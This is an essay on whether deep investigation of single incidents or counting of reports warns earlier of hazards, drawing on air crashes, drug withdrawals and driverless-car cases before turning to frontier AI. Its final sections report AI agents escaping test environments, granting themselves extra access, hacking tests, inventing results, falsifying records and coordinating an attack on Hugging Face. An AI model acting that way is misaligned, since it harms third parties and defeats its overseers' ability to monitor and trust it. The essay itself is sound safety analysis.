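Supporters of deep investigation can argue that a single AI incident reveals more than a single air crash, because every copy of a model has the same weights. Two aircraft of the same type differ in wear and maintenance, and one may be missing bolts that the other has. If one copy of a model can attack a company, every other copy can too.

This is a good argument about what the copies could do, but it gives little evidence of how often they will do it. Kimi had the same weights in every run and evaded the type check in only 13% of them. Investigators choose a run because something went wrong in it, so they could end up with the same single alarming transcript from a model that attacks a company once in ten runs or from one that does so once in ten million.

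The same weights can also behave very differently in different situations. In the essay's experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, often cheated at puzzles, and changing its instructions did not easily stop it. When it played against a human, nearly all the cheating disappeared. An investigator who saw only the puzzles might have concluded that the model cheats whenever it can.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and only about 1,200 are known to have used the main message board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, so joining was normal behaviour for those models in that situation. But the agents were reading and encouraging one another, so these are not 533 independent results. They also don't show what the same models would do with solvable tasks and no other agents to follow.

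Generalising to other models is harder still. The attack involved two models, so the behaviour was not confined to one set of weights, but both came from OpenAI and may have had similar training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that severe misalignment in any company's frontier model is evidence about other companies' models, because likely causes such as badly designed training rewards are not specific to one company. It recommends that developers explain why they do not expect similar misalignment in their own models.

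Nobody has yet shown publicly that badly designed rewards led to the Hugging Face attack. A developer could get better evidence by recreating the situation in a sealed environment, with impossible tasks and a message board, and counting how many of its own agents joined an attack on a dummy company. It could repeat the test on each new model before release. An accurate copy would require the original tasks, messages and software settings, most of which OpenAI has not published.

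## Which method warned earlier in aviation and medicine?

Aviation and medicine have both counted reports and investigated single cases for decades, so we can ask, for a given hazard, which method revealed it first and whether the warning was new, early and specific.

### The 2025 collision over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a path marked on federal charts that crossed beneath the approach to that runway. A helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot altitude limit over the far bank would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and the gap would have been smaller if the helicopter had strayed towards the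 airport.

Before the January 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport, federal systems already held records of thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners there. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights from October 2021 to December 2024. In that period, a helicopter and a commercial aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically on 15,214 occasions. On 85 of those occasions, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

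NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the FAA had collected reports of these 80-odd serious close calls but that the NTSB was the first to draw attention to them. "The data was there," she told reporters, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C*.

The data was in many places, and the totals differed enormously:

| Source | Period | Close calls with helicopters near the airport | Average |
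|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through their airlines | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 a year |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 a year |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 a year |
| NASA's ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | 1 a year |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend | 2021–2024 | 78 | 1.6 a month |
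| Radar, within one nautical mile and 400 feet | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 a month |

The 85 pilot reports and the 85 closest radar encounters are different sets that happen to be the same size. Someone who read only the Army's reports would have concluded that there was no problem, although the radar data showed 13 encounters a day. Even after the crash, investigators received conflicting estimates, and nobody had a standard definition of a close encounter (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

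One of the counts was misleading. Airliners carry equipment that tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. From February 2020 to February 2025, pilots received these instructions on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked, so an analyst looking for the most dangerous airports would probably have passed over it. But the equipment gives no such instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, because they would too often be false alarms. The count therefore left out the airspace where the route and the approach crossed, and where the two aircraft collided at 278 feet.

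### Whether anybody read the counts

The FAA has software that scans radar data for risky encounters between aircraft and sends the worst to its staff for review. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it sent them 874 encounters from the Washington area, and they classified none as a near midair collision, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The reviewers mostly checked whether anybody had broken a rule, rather than how dangerous the encounter was. Often nobody had broken one, because controllers at Reagan National Airport routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding other aircraft.

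In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the later crash. The airport's own controllers formed a working group and proposed moving that stretch of Route 4 east, over a highway. In 2022 they used the FAA software's reports to identify three places with a high risk of collision, and asked for these "hotspots" to be marked on the helicopter chart. One was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office declined because its rules define a hotspot as a place on the ground.

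Both warnings concerned a specific stretch of river about a mile from the tower, and both included a proposed fix. The first came roughly 11 years before the crash and grew out of a single near miss, while the second came roughly two years before and grew out of a count. The NTSB could not find any written record of the 2013 proposal or of a reply, so that part of the story relies on group members' memories. Even so, Homendy's remark needs qualifying, because the controllers had already pointed to the danger, although the NTSB was apparently the first to publicise the radar totals.

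So counting did detect the hazard, though badly. The more serious failure was that the people who understood the counts could not change the route themselves, and nobody with the power to change it had to respond to them. An investigation of the 2013 near miss by a body with the NTSB's standing might have achieved more, or it might have ended up in the same queue.

Checking the route's design could have revealed the problem with less effort than either method. Anyone could have calculated the 75-foot gap from the charts and the slope of the approach, without waiting for an encounter. This is close to Leveson's view that safety work should mostly consist of checking designs before anything goes wrong. FAA rules required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for Washington. Monitoring ordinary flights would also have helped. Of 523 helicopter flights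 on that part of Route 4 in the 13 months to January 2025, 260 went above the altitude limit at least once. The Army did not know this because it did not routinely analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety.

Once people had died, the investigation produced results quickly. On March 11, 2025, 41 days after the collision, the NTSB urgently recommended closing that stretch of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using the runway, and three days later the FAA removed it from its charts. The Board approved the full report on January 27, 2026, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. In one recommendation, listed in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the Board asked the FAA to improve its counting of close encounters by defining the term and publishing a database of them.

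### The 737 MAX after its first crash

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. Investigators recovered the flight data recorder within days. It showed that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Software called MCAS was doing this in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. MCAS was new to the MAX, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

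The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7, nine days after the crash, telling pilots how to recover if the aircraft behaved this way. By late November, Indonesia's investigators had published a preliminary report with the recorder data. They also reported that the aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, the evening before. That crew had switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely. Their maintenance log entry did not mention this, so the next crew took off without knowing about it.

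This does well on all three tests as a warning about the second crash. It was new to the airlines and pilots, though not to the Boeing engineers who had designed MCAS. It came more than four months before the crash and identified the system at fault. No count could have done the same, because there had been only one crash and one near miss to count.

The FAA then estimated that the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime if nothing changed. A slide in the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record dates this analysis to December 3, 2018. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of about 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency in 2019, later told Congress that the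 analysis had shown an "unacceptable level of risk", but that the FAA had already begun to act on it by warning pilots.

The arithmetic helps explain the decision. Spread evenly over 45 years, 15.4 accidents is about one every three years, or about a 9% chance of one in the next 97 days. The chance should have been even lower, because fewer than 400 of the 4,800 aircraft were in service. On the 97th day, March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

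The FAA's estimate was probably too low, though the agency may also have been unlucky. It had concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If the true figure were 90 in 100, ten times as many crews would fail. Ethiopia's preliminary report found that the second crew switched off the motor as directed, but could not then move the tail surface by hand. Investigators had identified the right system within weeks, but the remedy still depended on an untested assumption about pilots.

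Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established its cause. The FAA relied on satellite tracking and wreckage evidence that suggested the two flights were similar. As with the 737 rudder, comparing two cases settled a question that one case had left open. Indonesia's final report on the first crash appeared in October 2019, a year after that crash and seven months after the second. It came too late to warn of the second crash, so the case for investigation here depends entirely on what investigators released before that report.

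### Thalidomide and the drugs that followed it

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957 as a mild sedative, and doctors there and elsewhere gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe defects in more than 10,000 children, many of whom were born with hands or feet attached almost directly to the body.

The warning about thalidomide came from individual doctors. In mid-November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, telephoned the German manufacturer and then wrote to it about his suspicions. The company withdrew the drug before the end of the month, and the British distributor followed in early December. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, published a short letter in *The Lancet* on December 16. He wrote that serious abnormalities normally occurred in about 1.5% of babies but in almost 20% of those whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and he asked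 whether other doctors had seen the same. His letter is more famous than Lenz's, but it appeared after the drug had been withdrawn in both countries.

The thalidomide warnings relied on more than one case, though they are often cited as the triumph of the single case report. McBride's letter compares two rates, and Lenz had questioned a series of families. Lenz needed to question them because the cause could not be identified from the defects alone. German paediatricians had been showing one another affected babies since 1960 without suspecting a sedative, and many mothers did not remember taking it until Lenz went back and asked about it by name.

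The warning was new and specific, but it came four years after the drug went on sale. West Germany had no national register of birth defects, which would probably have shown a rise in 1959 or 1960, though not the reason for it. Several countries set up counting systems in response to the disaster, including Britain's Yellow Card scheme for reporting side effects, which began in 1964.

For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched for every drug that a company or regulator had withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects. The supporting evidence for 72% of the withdrawals consisted of case reports.

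This strongly supports paying attention to individual patients, but it does not show that case reports did better than counts 72% of the time, because for many of these drugs nobody had carried out a large study to compare the case reports with. A regulator who acts on 30 similar case reports is also coming close to counting. The warnings were often slow to have any effect. The median time from the first report of the side effect to the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently get shorter over the six decades.

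### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. It was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and tens of millions of people took it. It also raised the risk of heart attacks, but no doctor could have learned this from a single patient's case.

The trial that ended rofecoxib's sale compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 people who had had bowel growths removed. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on the drug and 0.78 on the placebo. A doctor with 100 such patients on rofecoxib would therefore expect one or two events a year instead of about one, and would have a 22% chance of seeing none.

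Merck withdrew rofecoxib on September 30, 2004, but a trial of about 8,000 patients had found the first strong sign of heart risk in 2000. In that trial, 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had lowered the risk or rofecoxib had raised it.

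Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, later combined the trials in the order they finished. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and those on rofecoxib had a little over twice the risk of the others. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

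As with the Washington collision, the rofecoxib data existed years before anybody acted on them. They were also much better data, because a randomised trial has a known number of patients and a comparison group, whereas voluntary reports have neither. Even disproportionality analysis works poorly for reactions that doctors see every week and have no reason to blame on a drug. Rofecoxib is therefore good evidence for measuring rates, but much weaker evidence for collecting incident reports.

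### When one case is enough

These examples suggest a rule, which is that single cases reveal rare and distinctive harms while counts reveal more of a common one. The arithmetic behind it is simple. Suppose a drug multiplies the rate of some harm by *R*. Then out of every *R* cases among people who take it, one would have happened anyway, so the share that the drug caused is

(*R* − 1) / *R*

In the placebo trial, *R* for rofecoxib was 1.92, which gives 48%. Even someone who knew everything the trial found could do no better than a coin toss when asked whether the drug had caused a particular patient's heart attack. In McBride's letter *R* was about 13, which gives 93%. For the limb defects alone it would have been well over 99%, because they almost never occur otherwise. (The formula assumes that the drug adds cases and does not merely bring forward ones that were coming anyway.)

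This shows that "rare" is slightly the wrong word. Thalidomide harmed a large proportion of the babies exposed to it at the critical stage of pregnancy. What made each case informative was that the harm was rare *without* the drug. How often the hazard causes harm is a separate matter, and it determines how soon anyone will see a case:

| | The hazard causes harm fairly often | The hazard seldom causes harm |
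|---|---|---|
| **The harm almost never happens otherwise** | A few cases are enough, and they come soon (thalidomide) | One case can be enough, but people may wait a long time for it (737 MAX) |
| **The harm often happens anyway** | Only a comparison of rates will show it (rofecoxib) | Neither method is likely to work |

The bottom right cell deserves more attention. If a drug doubles the risk of a cancer that one person in 100,000 develops each year, even a million users would have only ten extra cases a year. No patient's tumour would look unusual, and people might never notice the increase.

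Single cases can mislead when the harm is a common one. In the 1970s people began to suspect Debendox, a drug for morning sickness, because some women who took it had babies with birth defects. But about 3% of babies have a serious defect anyway, and some 33 million women had taken the drug, so roughly a million such births would be expected even if it were harmless. The manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of the cost of lawsuits. Large studies found no increase in defects, and the same combination of ingredients returned to the American market in 2013. McBride, who had been right about the distinctive harm caused by thalidomide, was among those who wrongly blamed Debendox. In 1993 a tribunal struck him off the medical register for falsifying research on another drug.

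The Washington collision fits the rule less well. Close encounters were common and each looked ordinary, so only counts should have revealed the danger. Yet one near miss in 2013 was enough to alert the controllers, who knew the airspace and could see why it would happen again. People can therefore learn more from a single case than the rule implies if they understand the mechanism, which doctors rarely do with a heart attack.

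Single cases probably give earlier warning of some AI hazards, and counts give earlier warning of others. Ordinary software does not normally break into another company on its own, so one well-documented case is strong evidence of a new hazard. A hiring model that rejects qualified women slightly more often than equally qualified men is more like rofecoxib, which raised the risk of heart attacks. Rejections and heart attacks are both common anyway, so detecting the increase requires comparing many cases.

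### Warnings that worked

All these cases are disasters, which biases the comparison, because when a warning works there is usually no disaster to study. If the FAA had moved Route 4 in 2013, nobody would now describe the near miss as a precursor.

We can occasionally see what a warning prevented because the disaster happened somewhere else. In December 1960 a British doctor, Leslie Florence, described four patients who had numb or tingling hands and feet after taking thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration, read his letter and demanded more evidence of safety, including in pregnancy. She was still withholding approval when the news about birth defects arrived, so the United States largely escaped them. Florence's letter concerned a different side effect, but it may have been one of the most valuable case reports in medicine. It would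 be almost unknown if Europe had been as cautious, because there would have been no disaster to show what it helped prevent.

Starting from disasters also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Pilots filed 16,116 voluntary reports concerning Reagan National between February 2020 and October 2024, and 85 of them, about one in 190, described close calls with helicopters. The rest described other problems, most of which did not end in a crash. An analyst in 2024 would have had to pick out the helicopter reports without knowing which problem would lead to a crash. The study of 462 withdrawn drugs has the same limitation, because it did not count the case reports that raised alarms about safe drugs.

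The NTSB wrote the main account of how the FAA neglected its data, and an investigating agency has some reason to find that counting without investigation was not enough. That is not a reason to dismiss the account, which is detailed and whose figures the FAA has not seriously disputed. But a fair test of the two methods would have to give analysts everything known on some past date, and nothing later, and ask which hazards they would act on. Researchers could then compare the analysts' lists with what happened, counting false alarms as well as hits.

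## Which method warned earlier in automated driving?

Automated driving is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI. The cars rely on machine learning, and a handful of companies run nearly all the driverless taxis in the United States and keep changing their software. Between them, two federal agencies also apply both methods to the same vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, requires companies to report crashes and can make them recall defective products. A software recall usually means sending out an update. The NTSB investigates a few events in depth but can only recommend changes.

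### What car companies must report

In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires the companies it names to report a crash on a public road if either of two kinds of system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The first is Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while a human watches the road. The second is an automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, which does all the driving under certain conditions.

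NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out two deadlines:

- **Five days** after the company learns of the crash, if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, a crash after which a vehicle needed towing also counts.
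- **The 15th of the following month** for less serious crashes, which only companies with automated driving systems must report. These crashes count if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved.

These rules date from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Companies previously had one day to report the worst crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, this forced them to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. The amendment also ended the monthly statements from companies that had nothing to report. That saves paperwork, but a company that files nothing may now have had no crashes or may have failed to report them. NHTSA looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and complaints.

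NHTSA gives no exact total, but says it has reviewed thousands of reports since 2021. It expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year, 5,425 involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving driver assistance. The Order names 106 companies. NHTSA therefore has far less trouble with small counts than an AI regulator would, except when it looks for one type of failure at one company.

The agency still warns against using the totals to compare companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company whose cars automatically send back detailed data may also report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reports, saying it could ask for mileage during an investigation. It called the Order an "early-warning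 mechanism" that helps it decide which crashes to follow up. So in practice the Order works more like NASA's reporting system for pilots than like a set of accident statistics.

The Order also leaves out near misses, which is a large gap. It counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact, and NHTSA declined in 2026 to require near-miss reports because they would add to the burden on companies.

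### Tesla's Autopilot and the driver's attention

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB reported in September 2017 that the lorry driver had failed to give way, but that the Tesla driver had also relied too heavily on the automation, and that Autopilot's design had let him. During the 37 minutes he used Autopilot on that trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

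Tesla's Autopilot used force on the steering wheel to judge whether drivers were paying attention. The NTSB concluded that this was a poor measure, since someone can hold the wheel without looking at the road. It asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find a better one, and to stop drivers from using driver-assistance systems on roads the systems were not designed for.

NHTSA had examined the same crash and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also reported that Teslas had almost 40% fewer crashes per mile after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Quality Control Systems, a consulting firm, later sued for the data and found that the mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. Because those cars may not have been typical and the other cars' records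 were incomplete, neither figure shows whether Autosteer was safe or dangerous.

NHTSA began another investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 after identifying 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or a related feature hit vehicles or otherwise crashed at emergency scenes. Counting these crashes added useful information, because the 2017 report had not mentioned parked fire engines. NHTSA widened the inquiry, reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because crashes had continued.

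The NTSB had therefore identified the central weakness almost four years before NHTSA opened its inquiry into the cluster, and more than six years before the recall. Its warning was specific enough to act on, but Tesla had still not formally answered the recommendations in October 2021, when the NTSB's chair publicly complained. NHTSA's count came later, but NHTSA could force a recall, and 956 crashes were harder to dismiss as the fault of one careless driver.

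### The Uber crash and what Macrae learned from it

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The operator who was supposed to take over was looking at her phone.

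Uber's crash record gave little hint of this. The NTSB found that the company's test cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves since September 2016. In 33 of those, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, so anyone reading the record would mostly have worried about other people's driving.

A count of vehicle damage looked much worse. Five days before Herzberg's death, an Uber manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that the cars should not be hitting things every 15,000 miles. He added that some operators seemed poorly trained. The news site The Information published the email that December. Miller had identified one of the conditions that allowed the crash, though he did not predict the crash itself. The two counts gave opposite impressions of the same programme because they counted different events.

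Carl Macrae, who studies how organisations manage risk, reanalysed the crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). He collected the public investigation reports and used constant comparative analysis, in which a researcher labels passages of text, compares them, and revises the groups until they fit the material. He identified five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people know) and cultural.

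The Uber crash suggests what each of these labels might cover. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, which left one distracted person as the main backup. That could be called a structural problem. The lack of a dedicated safety manager in the self-driving unit is an organisational problem, and the changing classifications are a technological one. The failure to consider people who cross the road away from a crossing might be epistemic. The NTSB itself criticised Uber's safety culture.

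Macrae shows that one accident can reveal much more than a software fault. An AI developer could use his five headings to check an investigation for omissions. For example, a report might explain what the model did but not why nobody was watching. His method cannot show how common any of these problems are or which mattered most. The headings are also broad enough to fit almost any accident, so finding an example of each proves little. Macrae could work from public documents only because the NTSB had already obtained Uber's data and interviewed its staff.

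### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise hired the consultancy Exponent, whose engineers found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor crash of that kind. The car also failed to recognise that a person was underneath it, although one of its cameras had captured her legs.

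Shortly before the crash, Cruise claimed that over its first million driverless miles its cars had been in 65% fewer collisions than human drivers doing similar work. Even if the claim was right, that comparison could not have revealed this fault. Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, so the expected number of such crashes was between 0.05 and 0.5.

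The crash report that Cruise filed under the Standing General Order the next day left out the dragging, and so did a follow-up report. NHTSA's data therefore included another injured pedestrian but not the fact that the car had dragged her after first stopping. On October 24, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, had internet trouble, and did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars that November. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

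Deep investigation clearly did better here, though too late to help the woman under the car. It depended on someone outside Cruise comparing the company's account with the recording. A regulator that receives only short summaries from an AI developer could easily miss an omission like Cruise's.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign from its side. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped for buses and then drove on too soon. Nobody had been hurt, which makes this a better test of early warning than the earlier cases:

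| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches much of its fleet in mid-September |
| September 22 | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case. On the same day a Waymo car drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta, as a news report later shows |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation because of the Atlanta report |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause |
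| November 5–17 | Waymo updates its cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin, Texas, and the NTSB opens an investigation later that month |
| March 25 | Another car passes an Austin bus |
| November 9 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records an investigation that started from a single event. The investigators also reasoned that other cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The Standing General Order did not help because the car had not hit anything. A crash report under the Order did prompt a separate inquiry in January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

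Waymo found the cause by counting. Its engineers were examining why its cars were passing school buses more often, and they traced the increase to the August software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses. The new software changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do, and some cars wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus and should move.

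Waymo knew of 12 related police or school citations between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, that is about one for every 1.2 million miles. This rate would have been ambiguous because American schools reopen in August and September, so cars would pass more buses in autumn than in July even if the software had not changed. The number of times a car met a stopped bus is a better denominator. In its December *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle.

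The software update did not end the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that by mid-January 2026 Austin's school district had counted about two dozen cases since the start of the school year, none involving a collision. The NTSB then examined individual cases and found one that the software explanation had not covered. On January 12 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop signs were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

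Better driving software alone would not necessarily prevent a human from giving the wrong answer. Every Waymo car may rely on the same remote workers, so the failure is a useful warning even if Waymo's cars behave better around school buses than people do. Waymo says they do, and it may be right, since five other vehicles also passed that bus.

The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published these preliminary facts in March. It later added the March 25 case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take the usual one to two years, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

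NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first known case in September 2025.

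Both methods gave early warnings in this case, but of different faults. Waymo's internal count led engineers to a software fault within weeks. Continued reports from the school district showed that something was still wrong. Close study of one event then identified a mistake outside the car.

### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

NHTSA does not routinely collect mileage, but companies can measure it and the agency can demand it. A mile is a fairly stable unit, even though driving one past a school is riskier than driving one on an empty road. General-purpose agents have no equivalent unit. Even if companies agreed on what counts as a run, the incident rate per run could change just because customers gave agents different jobs.

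Crashes are also much easier to recognise than agent incidents. NHTSA can define a crash by physical impact, and a crash usually leaves damage that somebody notices. An agent that reads a file without permission may leave the file unchanged, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for more than two months.

The school-bus case is closer to that of AI agents because a car can illegally pass a bus without hitting anything. But the law defines when a driver must stop, and cameras on Austin's buses recorded cars passing them. Much of what AI agents do happens on private computers, where the developer may hold the only detailed record.

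## What investigations and counts revealed about frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic already had transcripts of agents getting out of their test environments. Those records did not prevent the attack, perhaps because nobody knew what to look for until one striking event made it clear, or perhaps because people had good enough information but did not act on it.

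### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

On May 19, 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra access rights, invented results and tried to hide what they had done.

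METR took some of these incidents from public documents such as system cards, which developers publish with new models. Companies told METR about others privately, and it caught some agents cheating in its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a chart that plots each incident by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and what the agent did to avoid detection.

The 44 incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many runs the companies searched to find theirs. METR's own tests are more informative. In some runs that appeared to succeed at very long tasks, the agent had hacked the test or otherwise cheated. Anyone who examined only failed runs would have missed these, which supports Hollnagel's advice to study work that seems to have gone well.

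METR's main finding about behaviour was that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish the task or appear to finish it. This came close to describing what happened in July. METR also thought that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from a company that was actively looking.

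The report came early, 53 days before agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, but it was less specific. A developer could have concluded that it should check its tests for impossible tasks, but METR's general conclusions did not identify any component to repair. The assessment covered February and March, so it could not include the messages that OpenAI's agents started leaving one another in May.

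Two earlier episodes had attracted public attention, but neither involved an agent choosing to attack an outside company. One was a cyber-espionage campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's model Claude. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, notes that people directed that campaign. In the other, Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment, but a simulated user had told it to, and it attacked no third party.

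### Why the attack surprised Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra of METR began investigating the attack at OpenAI ten weeks after METR published its catalogue. She later wrote that she had still started with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened.

Cotra had thought that a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent had launched several helpers. She had seen reports of agents "leaving notes" for one another, but thought they might be garbled descriptions of the summaries that agents write for themselves. She had assumed the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. She was also surprised by how willing agents were to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and by how hard they worked to falsify their records.

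She already knew that agents had escaped, so it was the scale and cooperation that surprised her. Six months earlier, the typical publicly documented case was a single agent that altered a test or opened a file of answers. METR's chart could have shown that the July agents overstepped their limits further and were more deceptive, but neither axis measures how many agents took part. More single-agent incidents like the earlier ones would probably not have prepared her for 1,200 agents working together.

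Her reaction to the notes is more troubling because she had the right clue and considered an innocent explanation for it. She realised her mistake when she read the transcripts and messages. This is good evidence for investigating single incidents, at least when a new kind of behaviour first appears.

Cotra now expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. She also doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because agents could get better at hiding evidence of what they did. The forecast relies partly on comparing July with the milder cheating of six months earlier, and one jump, even a large one, is weak evidence about the size of the next. But developers can prepare without knowing the rate of progress, because agents have already come close to doing this.

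### What OpenAI's staff knew before July

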